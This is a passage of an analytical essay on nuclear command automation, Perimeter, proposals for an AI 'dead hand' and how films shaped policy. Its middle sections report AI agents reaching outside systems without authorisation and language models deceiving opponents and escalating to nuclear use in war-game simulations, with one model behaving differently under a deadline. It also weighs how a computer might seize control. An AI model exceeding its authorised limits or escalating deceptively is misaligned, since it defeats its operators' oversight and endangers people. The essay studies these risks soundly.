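The remedies depend on which attacker a government has in mind. A group of former officials and experts convened by the Nuclear Threat Initiative concluded that better computer security would not be enough, and that the threats "will require changes to U.S. nuclear policies and posture", according to NTI's *New report finds nuclear weapons and related systems increasingly vulnerable to cyberattack*. Futter wants the United States and Russia to keep nuclear command systems simple and separate from other military networks, and to take missiles off high alert so that a false warning puts leaders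 under less time pressure. These measures would help against faults as well as hackers.

He also proposes that the two countries promise not to hack each other's nuclear systems. He concedes that neither could verify the other's compliance in the usual way and that the promise would not stop terrorists. It would not stop a teenage hacker either, but it would apply to the governments most able to break into those systems.

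## Whether a machine could launch by itself

A hacker who broke into a nuclear command system would be most dangerous if a computer there could fire missiles without human help. Fiction gives computers this power in two ways that viewers easily confuse. In *Dr. Strangelove*, the doomsday machine retaliates automatically, as its builders intended. Skynet and Colossus turn on the people who gave them the weapons. The Soviet Union came fairly close to building the machine in *Dr. Strangelove*. No computer is known to have used nuclear weapons against its operators' wishes, so the evidence about a machine like Skynet is much less direct.

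### Perimeter, step by step

Many English-language accounts of Perimeter, the Soviet system for retaliating after the leaders were dead, rely on a 2009 Wired article by Nicholas Thompson. He interviewed Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel who had helped build the system.

Perimeter was inactive until someone switched it on. Officials would do this during a crisis, according to ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*. Seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors then monitored continuously for signs of a nuclear explosion. If they detected any, the system tried to contact political and military leaders. In an account broadcast by KPBS (2009), Perimeter would shut itself off if they answered, since they could give the orders themselves. If nobody answered, the power to launch passed to a junior official in a bunker.

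Daily Kos (2009), a political blog, describes the bunker in a passage that seems to come from the journalist David Hoffman, who wrote a book about the system. Three or four duty officers sat in a concrete globe deep underground outside Moscow. They had to check that the system was on, that they had lost contact with the Kremlin and the commanders, and that there was evidence of nuclear strikes. If all three conditions were met, they could launch command rockets, which would send the attack order to the larger missiles.

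Early warning systems detect launches, but Perimeter's sensors detected explosions, so sunlight on clouds or a faulty chip in a warning computer could not have triggered them. Hoffman told ABC News that the system was meant to relieve pressure on aging leaders by giving them more time. A leader who had switched it on could wait to find out whether a warning was false, because retaliation no longer depended on his survival. Perimeter could have let people decide more slowly, whereas automation in the films takes the decision away from them.

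This purpose would also explain the secrecy. A machine meant to reassure its owners can work in secret, but one meant to frighten the enemy is useless if the enemy doesn't know about it, as Dr. Strangelove complains in the film.

### How automatic it was

Accounts disagree about whether the officers in the bunker had a real choice. Blair, who revealed the system in 1993, described one that might not have needed them. The Independent reported that, in his account, the Kremlin activated the system with a coded instruction and the sensors then set off the communications rockets automatically. Blair (1993) based his account on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system, and American officials corroborated key details.

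Hoffman said Perimeter "wasn't fully automatic" and called its officers a human firewall. The Daily Kos passage adds that Soviet planners drew up a version without officers but decided it was too risky. The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn’t Have An Automatic “Dead Hand” Trigger* notes that experts for years described Perimeter as entirely automatic.

Some of this disagreement may be about which step was automatic. Hoffman's book says that Perimeter became "ultrafast and automated" once the leadership gave the order. That is consistent with his later denial if people decided whether to fire the command rockets and machines did the rest. The War Zone compares Perimeter with an American system that also sent launch orders to missile crews from a transmitter on a rocket. Either a person or a computer could launch such a rocket.

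The best-known test took place on 13 November 1984, when American intelligence monitored two Soviet missile launches 40 minutes apart, one of a communications rocket and one of an SS-18 that the Soviet military fired by remote control. The test is good evidence that the relay worked, but it doesn't show whether a person or a machine launched the communications rocket.

The version with officers has somewhat better support, since it comes from a man who helped build the system and from Hoffman's later research. It is unclear how much protection the officers provided. Hoffman said that some people expected them to obey like cogs in a machine and others expected them to deliberate. Their only evidence would have been the system's sensors and the silent telephones, so they would have had little basis for deliberation.

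The chance that Perimeter would launch by mistake in a given crisis depends on several things going wrong together:

P(false launch) = *S* × *C* × *O*

*S* is the chance that the sensors wrongly indicate a nuclear explosion while the system is on, *C* is the chance that the leaders are then out of contact, and *O* is the chance that the officers then launch. If, for illustration, these are 1 in 1,000, 1 in 100 and 1 in 2, the chance of a false launch is their product, 1 in 200,000. But a heavy conventional attack on Moscow could shake the ground and cut communications at the same time. If the attack made the loss of contact certain, the chance of a false launch would rise to 1 in 2,000. In Blair's version, without the officers, it would be 1 in 1,000.

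In a study of inadvertent nuclear war, RAND treated a false indication of attack from Perimeter as one of three main scenarios. The others were a false alarm in early warning and the escalation of a conventional war near Russia. In the illustration, the conventional war is also what makes Perimeter most dangerous, so these two scenarios could occur together.

Perimeter's present condition is uncertain. IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* relayed Thompson's report that it had started operating in 1985 and was still active. Viktor Yesin, a former commander of Russia's missile forces, later said it had been improved and was functioning. The Moscow Times (2020) reported in November that President Putin had urged officials to keep upgrading the nuclear command system, and mentioned reports that Perimeter would launch missiles automatically. But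 Smith (2009), in *the dead hand*, writes that former Soviet officials doubted the system's reliability in interviews since declassified. Russia benefits if its enemies believe that Perimeter works, so Yesin's statement is weak evidence that it does.

### An American dead hand

Two American deterrence specialists, Lowther and McGiffin (2019), propose a more automatic system in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*. They argue that new Russian and Chinese weapons are leaving the president too little time to respond to an attack. They cite a RAND engineer's estimate that a hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at more than five times the speed of sound, might arrive six minutes after launch. Stealthy cruise missiles might arrive without warning and destroy parts of the command system before the main attack.

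They consider three other responses. The United States could put its land-based missiles on trucks and trains so that enough would survive a first strike. It could attack first when intelligence showed that an enemy was about to launch. Or it could station missiles close to its enemies, to give them equally little time to react and push them towards arms control. Each has serious drawbacks, such as accepting many American deaths in the first case and starting the nuclear war in the second.

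Lowther and McGiffin's fourth option is an AI system that would detect an attack, choose among responses the president had approved in advance for different attacks, and order one. They write that this would go far beyond Perimeter, because the system would act on "its own assessment of the inbound threat".

They are more cautious than their title suggests. They admit that AI often fails and that a system cannot learn nuclear war by repetition, as a computer learns the board game Go. They also say their main concern is the shrinking decision time, not whether the United States adopts this particular remedy. Still, they published a second article in War on the Rocks in March 2024, titled "America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever".

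Lowther and McGiffin expected people to compare their idea with *Dr. Strangelove*, *WarGames* and *The Terminator*, and Field (2019) did so in *Strangelove redux*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. The comparison is unfair in one respect, since their system would choose among responses that a president had approved and would not destroy all life on Earth.

| | Machine in *Dr. Strangelove* | Perimeter, by most accounts | Lowther and McGiffin's system |
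|---|---|---|---|
| Reacts to | Any nuclear attack | Signs of explosions, plus lost contact with leaders | Its own assessment that an attack is on the way |
| Human decision after detection | None | Duty officers in a bunker | None |
| Response | Destroys life on the Earth's surface | Orders the remaining missiles to launch | Orders a response that the president approved earlier |

In another respect, their system would be riskier than either of the others, because it would react to warnings rather than explosions. In the earlier illustration, two independent sensors gave the same false alert ten times in 1,000 years. A machine that launched whenever both sensors gave an alert would start a nuclear war by mistake about once a century.

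*Whither Skynet?* (O'Brien, 2019), the most detailed reply, disputes that warning time is shrinking. Luke O'Brien, a weapons analyst, points out that Russia's new hypersonic glide vehicle is slower over a long distance than an ordinary ballistic missile, so it would give the president more warning. Its unpredictable path would make its target harder to predict, but the president would still know roughly how many were coming. Russia's nuclear torpedo threatens ports, not the command centres in Nebraska. Cruise missiles fired from submarines near Washington are dangerous, but they have been since the Cold War. O'Brien thinks Russia designed many of these weapons to get past American missile defences, as Putin had said publicly.

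He is convincing about glide vehicles and torpedoes, but less so about cruise missiles. An old threat may still be unsolved, and a missile from a nearby submarine already leaves almost no time for the normal launch procedure.

O'Brien also argues that in a crisis, enemies would feed sensors false information and attack the satellites and networks that carry the data. This would be a problem even if Lowther and McGiffin were right about how little time leaders would have. A Go-playing computer always has the correct position of every piece, but a nuclear command system could not be guaranteed accurate data. If engineers made the system cautious enough to ignore doubtful data, it might delay just as a person would, and there would be little reason to have it.

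O'Brien does want AI to sort intelligence. Before the Cuban missile crisis, American analysts had photographs of a Soviet cargo ship loading at a base that stored nuclear warheads, and later photographs of the same ship unloading in Cuba. They did not connect the two until January 1963, after the crisis. Software that made the connection in time could have warned leaders who were planning to bomb and invade the island. To ensure retaliation, he prefers mobile command posts, a presidential aircraft that can refuel in flight, or letters in submarines telling their captains what to do if the government is gone. His argument would hold even if these cost more, since he has already argued that submarines at sea would survive.

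### Threats that nobody can take back

Lowther and McGiffin want automation to deter an attack, but a government could also use it for blackmail. Most threats to start a nuclear war are hard to believe because carrying them out would be suicidal. In the film, Dr. Strangelove explains that the doomsday machine solves this problem because it "rules out human meddling". Schelling later compared such commitments to a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws away the steering wheel, the other knows that only they can prevent a crash.

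In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) tested this idea in three survey experiments, with hypotheses registered in advance. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. They first read a version in which Putin warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces, without mentioning nuclear weapons, and then one in which he threatened to respond by firing at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries. Either Putin kept the launch decision himself, or he announced that AI would launch automatically as soon as Russian sensors detected a NATO attack. British and American intelligence confirmed that he had given the order and, in the automated version, that the system was on.

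The researchers asked how likely Russia was to use a nuclear weapon if NATO defied the threat, and whether Britain should defy it. They surveyed the British public in September 2023 and February 2024, and members of Parliament (MPs) in October 2024. Each member of the public read only one of the two explicit nuclear threats. There were so few MPs that each read both, in random order.

| Automated threat compared with Putin deciding | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs, 2024 |
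|---|---|---|---|
| People surveyed | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Estimated chance of nuclear use | 12 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |
| Support for defying Russia | Lower | No significant difference | About 9 points lower |
| Expected risk of an accidental launch | 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

In the first survey, 20 per cent of people strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 11 per cent when Putin would decide. But the description of the automated system stated that a computer "rather than Putin" would make the final decision. The second survey dropped this sentence, and the difference in support for defiance was no longer statistically significant. The public still found the automated threat more credible.

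MPs put the chance of nuclear use at 39.1 per cent for the automated threat and 38.5 per cent for the other one, so automation made almost no difference to what they expected Russia to do. It did make them less willing to fight. A simple account of deterrence does not predict this. A government that weighs the likely costs should back down when

*p* × *L* > *V*,

where *p* is the chance of a nuclear attack, *L* is the loss it would cause and *V* is the value of resisting. If *p*, *L* and *V* are all the same for both threats, the decision should be the same too.

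Schwartz and Horowitz suggest two explanations. MPs may have been less sure of their estimate when a computer was in charge, since nobody can bargain with it, and may have wanted to avoid the worst outcome. Or they may have thought voters would forgive them more easily for backing down from a machine. The study could not test either. The 9-point difference amounts to only about ten MPs, and the average moved by 0.18 points on the full seven-point scale.

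The threat's wording also affected how likely people thought nuclear use was. In the first survey, 35 per cent thought it likely after the vague warning, compared with 56 per cent after an explicit threat of either kind. A leader who wanted to frighten this group could get much of the effect by mentioning nuclear weapons, without building anything.

*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), their article for a general audience, describes the results less carefully. The summary near its start says that automated threats were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down. However, MPs did not find the threats more credible, and one public sample was not clearly more willing to back down.

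The experiment also tested automation under the most favorable conditions by having intelligence agencies confirm that the system was on. A real government could announce such a system and secretly keep a way to override it. Its enemy would have trouble finding out, and so would have less reason to believe that a launch would be automatic.

*Dr. Strangelove* therefore holds up fairly well as a story about incentives. Its scientist's argument has some experimental support, though more of it comes from the public than from the people a real threat would have to persuade. The film also raises the main objection, since the feature that makes the machine credible also prevents the Soviet leader from stopping it.

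### Why a computer would have trouble rebelling

Sceptics say Skynet remains fiction because computers have no authority to launch, no physical way to do it and no will of their own. Each reason is largely right about American nuclear forces today, but Perimeter and recent experience with AI weaken all three somewhat.

Singer's argument about authority is that no leader would give up the launch decision. But Perimeter shows that leaders may arrange for others to launch after their deaths, and Lowther and McGiffin would have a president hand over the decision while still alive. Any computer involved would be using authority that people had given it, as Skynet and Colossus do at first, rather than taking power.

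A computer can also influence a decision that it has no authority to make. Schwartz and Horowitz describe VRYAN, a Soviet program that estimated the risk of an American first strike. It controlled no weapons and had no goals of its own. Its operators gave it selected data that tended to confirm what they already believed about American aggression, so its estimates made their fears look like the result of a calculation. This bias contributed to a scare in 1983, when the Soviet Union raised the readiness of its nuclear forces during a NATO exercise.

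The lack of a physical path is the strongest of the three reasons. A program that took over an office computer at a missile base could not turn a launch key, and a false order from it would be subject to the same codes and checks as one from a human hacker.

In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that AI agents being tested had reached outside computer systems without authorisation. The incidents did not involve nuclear systems, but they show that software can go beyond the limits its operators intended, so a rule confining an agent to a test cannot replace a physical barrier. They are much weaker evidence that an agent could cross a barrier that includes people and mechanical switches.

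A program doesn't need a will to do what WOPR does, which is to pursue an assigned goal by a forbidden route. Skynet's war requires much more, because the computer has to recognise that its operators want to switch it off and plan a war to stop them. Evidence that agents exceed their instructions makes a WOPR more plausible, but it doesn't show that a Skynet is close.

### Language models as national leaders

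Researchers have begun to test how AI would behave if it had a say in a nuclear crisis. They use large language models, the programs behind chatbots, because governments might consult them. In one of the early, fairly simple studies, Rivera and colleagues (2024) found that several models tended to escalate simulated conflicts. Another, by Lamparth and colleagues (2024), compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and their responses depended strongly on how the researchers framed the scenario.

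Payne (2026) ran a more elaborate test at King's College London, reported in *AI Arms and Influence*. Three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The scenarios included a dispute over resources, a threat to a regime's survival and a crisis in which each side feared a first strike. Twelve of the games had a deadline.

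On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and then chose a public statement and an action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at once, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from complete surrender to full nuclear war. Payne described the actions in words and did not show the models the scores he had assigned to them. To imitate accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced an action with a more aggressive one and notified only the side that had made the move.

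| Model | Used nuclear weapons on the battlefield or went further | Threatened to attack the enemy's homeland or went further | Reached full nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

These percentages are based on small counts. Each model appeared 14 times, counting both sides of its game against itself, so 7 per cent is one appearance and 14 per cent is two. Gemini deliberately chose full nuclear war by the fourth turn of the first-strike scenario. In his main text, Payne attributes both of GPT-5.2's cases to the accident rule, which pushed it to full war from actions that were already extreme, but in some footnotes he writes that GPT-5.2 chose full war itself. If the main text is right, a model deliberately chose to start an all-out nuclear war in only one of the 42 appearances.

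More worryingly, the models readily used smaller nuclear weapons and rarely gave ground. They could choose from eight kinds of concession, from a minimal one to surrender, but no model chose any. When a side threatened or used nuclear weapons, its opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

Peters's figure of 95 per cent for nuclear use by AI models came from Payne's study at the same college. In that study's main results, 95 per cent is the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals, which could mean only an alert or a show of force. The figures for individual models don't rule out an equally high share for actual use, but anyone who quotes the number should say whether it measures signals or use.

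GPT-5.2's behaviour changed the most between games with and without a deadline. Without a deadline, it used nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games and lost every game against the other models. With a deadline, it used them in every game and won 75 per cent. In one game, it spent 18 turns building a reputation for restraint, then launched a large nuclear attack just before time ran out. Someone who tested it only without a deadline would have thought it unusually peaceful.

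Payne concludes that safety tests should vary the time pressure as well as the scenario. This matters for a nuclear adviser because a launch decision has one of the shortest deadlines in government. Payne acknowledges that he did not play the same scenario with and without a deadline, so differences between the scenarios may explain part of the change.

### What the simulations leave out

Payne's models were playing characters. Their instructions gave one country a leader who took risks, so a model that played that leader aggressively was doing as instructed. Nobody died in the study, and the scenarios rewarded territory and reputation. The study also had no human players to compare with the models.

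People can be aggressive in such games too. Schwartz and Horowitz describe war games by Schneider and colleagues in which officers, officials and academics could exploit a computer weakness in an enemy's nuclear command system. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 per cent of the groups that could exploit the weakness launched a nuclear attack. The rules differed too much from those of Payne's games to show whether people are more cautious than Payne's models.

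*WarGames* is more hopeful, because its computer eventually gives up on nuclear war. The results of Payne's simulation support nearly the opposite lesson. Every game had a winner, even those that ended in full nuclear war, and the restrained version of GPT-5.2 lost. A program would learn from those results to escalate before its opponent did.

In *WarGames*, the computer WOPR learns not to play because the film's writers gave it a game in which nuclear war has no winner. That outcome depends more on the scoring than on artificial intelligence. If the writers had scored the game by surviving missiles, WOPR might have kept playing. Anyone who trained a real military system on simulations would have to decide how to score a destroyed city, and the system's advice would depend on that decision.

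Payne's models deceived their opponents in the game, but they never tried to leave it or take control of anything outside it. The study is therefore evidence about the advice a president might receive from a model, or about how a system like Lowther and McGiffin's might choose a response. It does not support the idea that a model would seize weapons to protect itself.

### Which machine is more likely

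Automatic retaliation was never far-fetched. The Soviet Union considered removing the last people from Perimeter, though by most accounts it decided against doing so. Better software has made such a system easier to build, and the British experiments give an ambitious leader a reason to want one. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but Russia, the source of the imagined threats in those experiments, was not part of that agreement.

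A computer is still unlikely to start a nuclear war in defiance of its operators as long as crews turn the keys. The 2026 agent incidents make it more plausible that software inside a military network would do something nobody had authorised, such as altering data or sending messages, but they do not show how it could launch a missile.

A government could enable a machine to launch by itself by building an automatic launch system for its own reasons. The system would connect sensors, launch orders and missiles without any people in between, so no crew could stop a program that misbehaved, whatever the cause. *The Terminator* is therefore more realistic about how the danger begins than about the computer's motives.

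## What officials did in response to the films

A film clarified or distorted nuclear policy only if officials did something differently because of it. American officials have responded to such films at least three times. The Air Force made its own film in the 1960s, President Reagan's government issued a directive on computer security in 1984, and the Missile Defense Agency circulated a memo in 2025. Only the directive changed policy, and it covered government computers in general.

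### The Air Force's answer to *Dr. Strangelove*

Around 1963, the Air Force began work on *SAC Command Post*, a film about how the Strategic Air Command controlled its bombers and missiles. It shows the underground headquarters near Omaha, Nebraska, and the gold telephone that would relay a presidential order to go to war. Its main message is that nobody could start a nuclear war through an "unauthorized launch". Bombers would return to base unless their pilots received a message to proceed, and crews would have to authenticate an order and act together before they could use a weapon.

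*The Air Force versus Hollywood* (Burr 2010) presents the Air Force's film as a rebuttal of *Fail-Safe* and *Dr. Strangelove*. William Burr, who edits declassified documents for the National Security Archive, infers this mainly from the dates. An officer in the film reads an Omaha newspaper that seems to date from June 1963, two months after the New York Times published an article in which Kubrick described his plot about a psychotic general. Burr writes that the timing "cannot have been coincidental", but elsewhere he says only that the stories "may have" worried the Air Force enough to make the film. He found very little information about the production and cites no document explaining why the film was made. If he is right, the Air Force started work before either Hollywood film opened, in response to novels and press coverage.

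Burr reports no change in procedure. The precautions shown in the film were also older than the stories it was made to answer. Positive control, the rule for bombers, was already in use in 1958, when the command first tested keeping nuclear-armed bombers constantly in the air. The airborne command post had been flying since February 1961, a year before *Fail-Safe* appeared in print, and would take over if the headquarters were destroyed.

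The film leaves out the conditional authority Eisenhower had given senior commanders to launch nuclear weapons. Burr calls this one of the most closely guarded secrets of the Cold War, so an unclassified film could hardly have mentioned it. The film's claim about unauthorised launches could have been literally true, because a general who used this authority in an emergency would have had permission. But an audience would have concluded that only the president could start a nuclear war, and *Dr. Strangelove* was more accurate on that point than the Air Force.

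According to Burr, the film also omits the extent to which bomber crews could have used their weapons on their own initiative, and the dangers of keeping armed bombers in the air. Bombers carrying nuclear weapons later crashed in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968, scattering radioactive debris.

The Air Force made *SAC Command Post* to protect its reputation, but there is no evidence that anyone ever showed the film to an audience. Burr suggests that it may have revealed too much, or that its boast that the command would "prevail if we have to fight" no longer suited President Johnson, who wanted calmer relations with Moscow.

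### The question Reagan asked

Reagan watched *WarGames* at Camp David on 4 June 1983, the day after its release. In MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity Policies*, co-writer Lawrence Lasker says he arranged the screening through Nancy Reagan. He had known the Reagans since childhood, when they came to his parents' dinner parties.

Four days later, Reagan described the plot to cabinet members and congressmen. He asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like it could really happen. Vessey returned a week later and told him that "the problem is much worse than you think".

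The journalist Fred Kaplan tells this story in *Dark Territory*, a history of cyber war that MEL Magazine quotes at length. He writes that Reagan's question set off a series of memos, studies and working groups that led to NSDD-145, a confidential directive Reagan signed on 17 September 1984. According to Kaplan, it warned that foreign intelligence services were already breaking into the new computers and communications equipment that agencies and companies were buying. The draft put the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, in charge of protecting this equipment. Congress later took that power away because Representative Jack Brooks of Texas objected to giving a spy agency a role in Americans' daily lives.

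The evidence that a film mattered is much stronger here than in the Air Force case. A president asked a question because of a film, a named official answered it, and Kaplan traces the steps from the answer to the directive. But the film did not tell the specialists anything new. Vessey's staff passed the question to Donald Latham, an assistant secretary of defense who had worked at the NSA. Latham replied quickly, which suggests he already knew the answer. He later took charge of drafting the directive.

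The screenwriters had learned about the problem from a specialist too. Willis Ware, a computer scientist at RAND, told Lasker that NORAD's computers were less isolated than the military claimed, because staff left a way in so they could work from home at weekends. Kevin Bankston, a technology lawyer, told MEL Magazine that Ware had been warning the Pentagon about intruders for years and that officials had ignored him. *WarGames* therefore most likely made the government act sooner on advice it already had. Nobody can say how much later Latham would have got his directive if Reagan had not seen the film.

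*WarGames* depicts both an intruder and a simulation mistaken for an attack. NSDD-145 dealt with intruders, although a simulation really had been mistaken for an attack. Official inquiries had reported on such warning errors in 1980 and 1981, before the film came out.

Officials seem to have narrowed the president's question as they looked into it. Reagan asked whether "something like this" could happen, which might have included a misplaced simulation. By Kaplan's account, Vessey then had his aides find out whether someone could hack into the military's most sensitive computers. But Mark Weinberg, a press aide who watched the film with Reagan, described the plot to MEL Magazine as a computer malfunction that nearly led to a nuclear disaster. If Vessey had remembered it the same way, he might have sent the question to the engineers who maintained the warning system.

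The screenwriters had also heard about false alarms. Lasker recalls that General Hartinger, the NORAD commander, mentioned them over a drink and complained that the Pentagon kept pressing him to take people out of the loop to speed up decisions. Hartinger liked the film's message that people should stay in the loop.

This focus on intruders would count as distortion only if it had drawn effort away from fixing the warning errors, and there is little sign that it did. NORAD had already made several repairs, and GAO traced the remaining problems to decisions made long before the film. No one has shown that NSDD-145 took money or staff from that work. On this evidence, the film helped add intrusion to the risks the government was addressing without displacing the warning errors.

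Congress made more direct use of *WarGames*. Bankston says that members watched clips from it at 1984 committee hearings on the first federal laws against hacking, where it was described as a realistic picture of the threat. Bankston comes closer than Puwal to showing that legislators relied on a film, but these laws concern computer crime. They might deter a teenager but would do little to stop a foreign intelligence service.

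Claims that *WarGames* changed nuclear policy are weaker. David Scott Lewis, a hacker who partly inspired the film's hero, says that the United States and Russia both disconnected more of their systems and put more people in the loop. He offers no evidence, and the directive, as Kaplan describes it, contains no such rule. Weinberg says that Reagan had settled his views on nuclear weapons well before the Camp David screenings, although he thinks the film reinforced them. As a loyal aide, Weinberg would be unlikely to say that a film had set the president's policy, but he did attend the screenings.

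### How often the interceptors hit

On 16 October 2025, the Pentagon's Missile Defense Agency circulated an internal memo about *A House of Dynamite*. Bloomberg obtained the memo and reported on it in *Pentagon Frets Over ‘A House of Dynamite’ Doomsday Scenario* (Bloomberg Government, 2025). According to a version of the story in The Japan Times, the memo was meant to ensure that the agency's leaders were not "surprised" if someone mentioned the film.

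In the film, soldiers in Alaska fire two interceptors at the missile heading for Chicago, and both fail. These interceptors have no explosive warhead and must collide with their target in space. The dispute involved four different figures for how often that works.

| Chance of a hit | Who gives it | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | The film's defense secretary | Early prototypes, according to the memo |
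| 61% | Another character | Controlled tests, according to the screenwriter, Noah Oppenheim |
| 55% | A report by the American Physical Society | All 20 interception tests since 1999 |
| 100% | The Missile Defense Agency's memo | Tests over "more than a decade" |

*Pentagon Disputes Netflix Series Over Claims on Missile Defense Reliability* (2025) concludes that estimates of missile defense reliability depend on what counts as a test and as a success. Oppenheim stood by his figure of 61 per cent, telling The Atlantic that many of the people he consulted thought it was very generous, according to EurAsian Times' *“Nuclear Attack” On Chicago, U.S. Missile Defense Shield Fails*.

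Laura Grego, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists who helped write the American Physical Society report, sided with the film. Grego (2025), in *A House of Dynamite Gets It Right*, points out that the agency had carried out only three of these tests in the past decade. Three successes out of three is a perfect record, but it proves very little. A system that hit its target only 37 per cent of the time would still pass three tests in a row about one time in twenty:

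0.37³ ≈ 0.05.

The three tests therefore rule out only hit rates below about 37 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. If the memo's "more than a decade" includes a fourth success, that limit rises to 47 per cent. The agency may well have improved its interceptors since the early failures, but its recent tests are also consistent with the film's hit rate of 61 per cent.

At that rate, two interceptors would both miss about 15 per cent of the time (0.39²) if they failed independently. That assumption may be too optimistic. Grego notes that one interceptor in the film suffers a malfunction that also occurred in three of the real test failures. If both interceptors had the same defect, firing the second would add little.

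Even the number of successes is debatable. In a 2006 test, the interceptor struck its target a glancing blow. The agency recorded a hit, but the Pentagon's independent testing office found that the target had survived.

Grego's more important objection is that all the tests were easy. Senator Edward Markey, a Democrat from Massachusetts, made the same complaint in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on 30 October (Senator Markey's office, 2025). He wrote that the tests had used known targets, perfectly timed launches and no realistic decoys, and he accused the department of dishonestly mischaracterising the results.

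The Pentagon's own testers are more positive, but their assessment is not much closer to the memo. *Missile Defense System*, the assessment for 2025 by the independent testing office, DOT&E, finds that the system has shown it can defend the country against a small number of missiles with simple countermeasures, such as basic decoys. This is compatible with Grego's statement that no test has included countermeasures that would challenge the system. The office lists the need for more realistic threats first among the programme's main problems. In December 2024, it rejected the agency's test plan because the plan lacked resources for future flight tests. In June 2025, the agency tracked a target that imitated an intercontinental missile but only simulated the interception.

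Grego thinks the film is only partly realistic. A single missile without decoys is about the simplest attack an enemy could mount, and she expects a competent enemy to send several warheads, disguise them or attack the sensors. The film correctly shows that the interceptors could miss, but their task would probably be harder than the one it depicts.

### The question nobody asked

Markey opens his letter with the 30 minutes between a missile's launch and its impact. He then asks Hegseth about the system's full test record, the data behind the 100 per cent claim, how closely the tests resemble a real attack, and the plans for the next five years of testing. He does not ask how long a president has to decide, who would give the briefing, or whether the president could safely wait.

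The seven-minute deadline on Blair's timeline would remain whether the interceptors' true hit rate was 55 or 100 per cent, because it comes from a large Russian attack on the American silos. The United States has 44 interceptors, too few to protect some 400 silos from such an attack. Better interceptors would help in the film, where a single hit would have saved Chicago and given the president much less reason to retaliate.

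In the passages the press quoted, the Pentagon also did not criticize the film's weakest point, that the president must answer a single missile within minutes. The most likely explanation is that the Missile Defense Agency is responsible for interceptors, not for advising the president. The agency corrected the part of the film that made its own work look bad, as the Air Force had done in 1963.

Members of Congress later asked questions on the same subject. *As Trump Requests $1.5 Trillion for Pentagon, Sens. Markey and Merkley Press* (2026), from Senator Merkley's office, announces a letter in which Markey and his colleagues asked Hegseth for more information about Golden Dome, President Trump's planned missile shield. By then, its estimated price was $1.2 trillion.

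### A vocabulary for existing positions

Perhaps the stories change few minds in either direction, and officials use them to express what they already think. The reception of *A House of Dynamite* fits this view, because the memo that disputed the film also cited it as support. Task & Purpose's *Pentagon reportedly upset over Netflix’s nuclear war movie ‘A House of Dynamite’* reports that, according to the memo, the film shows that deterrence can fail and so "reinforces" the need for missile defence.

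In RAND's *'House of Dynamite' and Where U.S. Missile Defense Goes from Here* (2025), William Courtney and Peter Wilson hope the film will revive interest in missile defense. They suggest examining interceptors in space and even nuclear-armed ones. Grego draws the opposite lesson, calling Golden Dome a waste of money that encourages an arms race. She wants the United States and Russia to keep to their treaty limits while they negotiate.

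Courtney and Wilson also write that *Dr. Strangelove* and *Fail-Safe* reveal inadequate air and missile defences. That is true in a sense, but the defences that fail in those films are Soviet, and the American president wants them to succeed. Most viewers would probably not say the films were about air and missile defence.

Reynolds (2023), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, calls references to popular culture "rhetorical repertoires" that American defence officials draw on to explain the stakes, risks and uses of military AI. In 2016 General Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, spoke of a "Terminator conundrum", mainly to raise the ethical problem of a machine that could kill people and whose thinking nobody could know. Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense, asked how the United States should respond "if our competitors go to Terminators", using the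 film to describe a military competition that it might lose.

Lieutenant General John Shanahan told Congress that people had to believe military AI was "real and not just science fiction", because sceptics had not seen it work. All three men were discussing military AI in general, so their remarks are only indirect evidence about nuclear systems.

Daniel Drezner, who has written about technology and international relations, explains in *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts* that people find such references hard to avoid because of the availability heuristic, the habit of judging something by the examples that come most easily to mind. History offers few examples of new technology threatening to end the world, so experts and the public both turn to films. An official's mention of the Terminator may therefore show only that the film is widely known.

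Reynolds thinks, however, that talk of Terminators can do harm by distracting officials from ordinary uses of AI, such as processing data and supporting decisions, and by making faster military development seem like the route to safety. He also accepts that science fiction has sometimes influenced policy directly.

The events of 1983 are the hardest to explain on this third view, that a film only gives specialists a better way to describe an old concern. The view fits Latham, who already thought that military computers were vulnerable and gained a president's attention, but not Reagan, who seems to have asked his question because he did not know the answer. Even if the view is right, a film can determine which concern reaches the president first.

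### Why anecdotes cannot settle it

These cases are memorable because officials reacted. No one keeps a record of officials who watched *WarGames* or *The Day After* and did nothing in response, so it is impossible to say how often a film has any effect. Some of the witnesses also have reasons to exaggerate the films' influence. MEL Magazine's account relies heavily on a *WarGames* screenwriter, a hacker who inspired the film's hero, and a lawyer who went into technology policy partly because of science fiction.

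NORAD repaired its warning computers after the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 without prompting from a film. Ware's warnings about intruders seem to have had little effect for years, but a directive followed within 15 months of *WarGames*. This is weak evidence that fiction matters more when a danger has not yet shown itself. False missile warnings are hard to ignore, though, while a successful intruder may leave no trace, and that difference could explain the timing of the repairs even if films had no influence.

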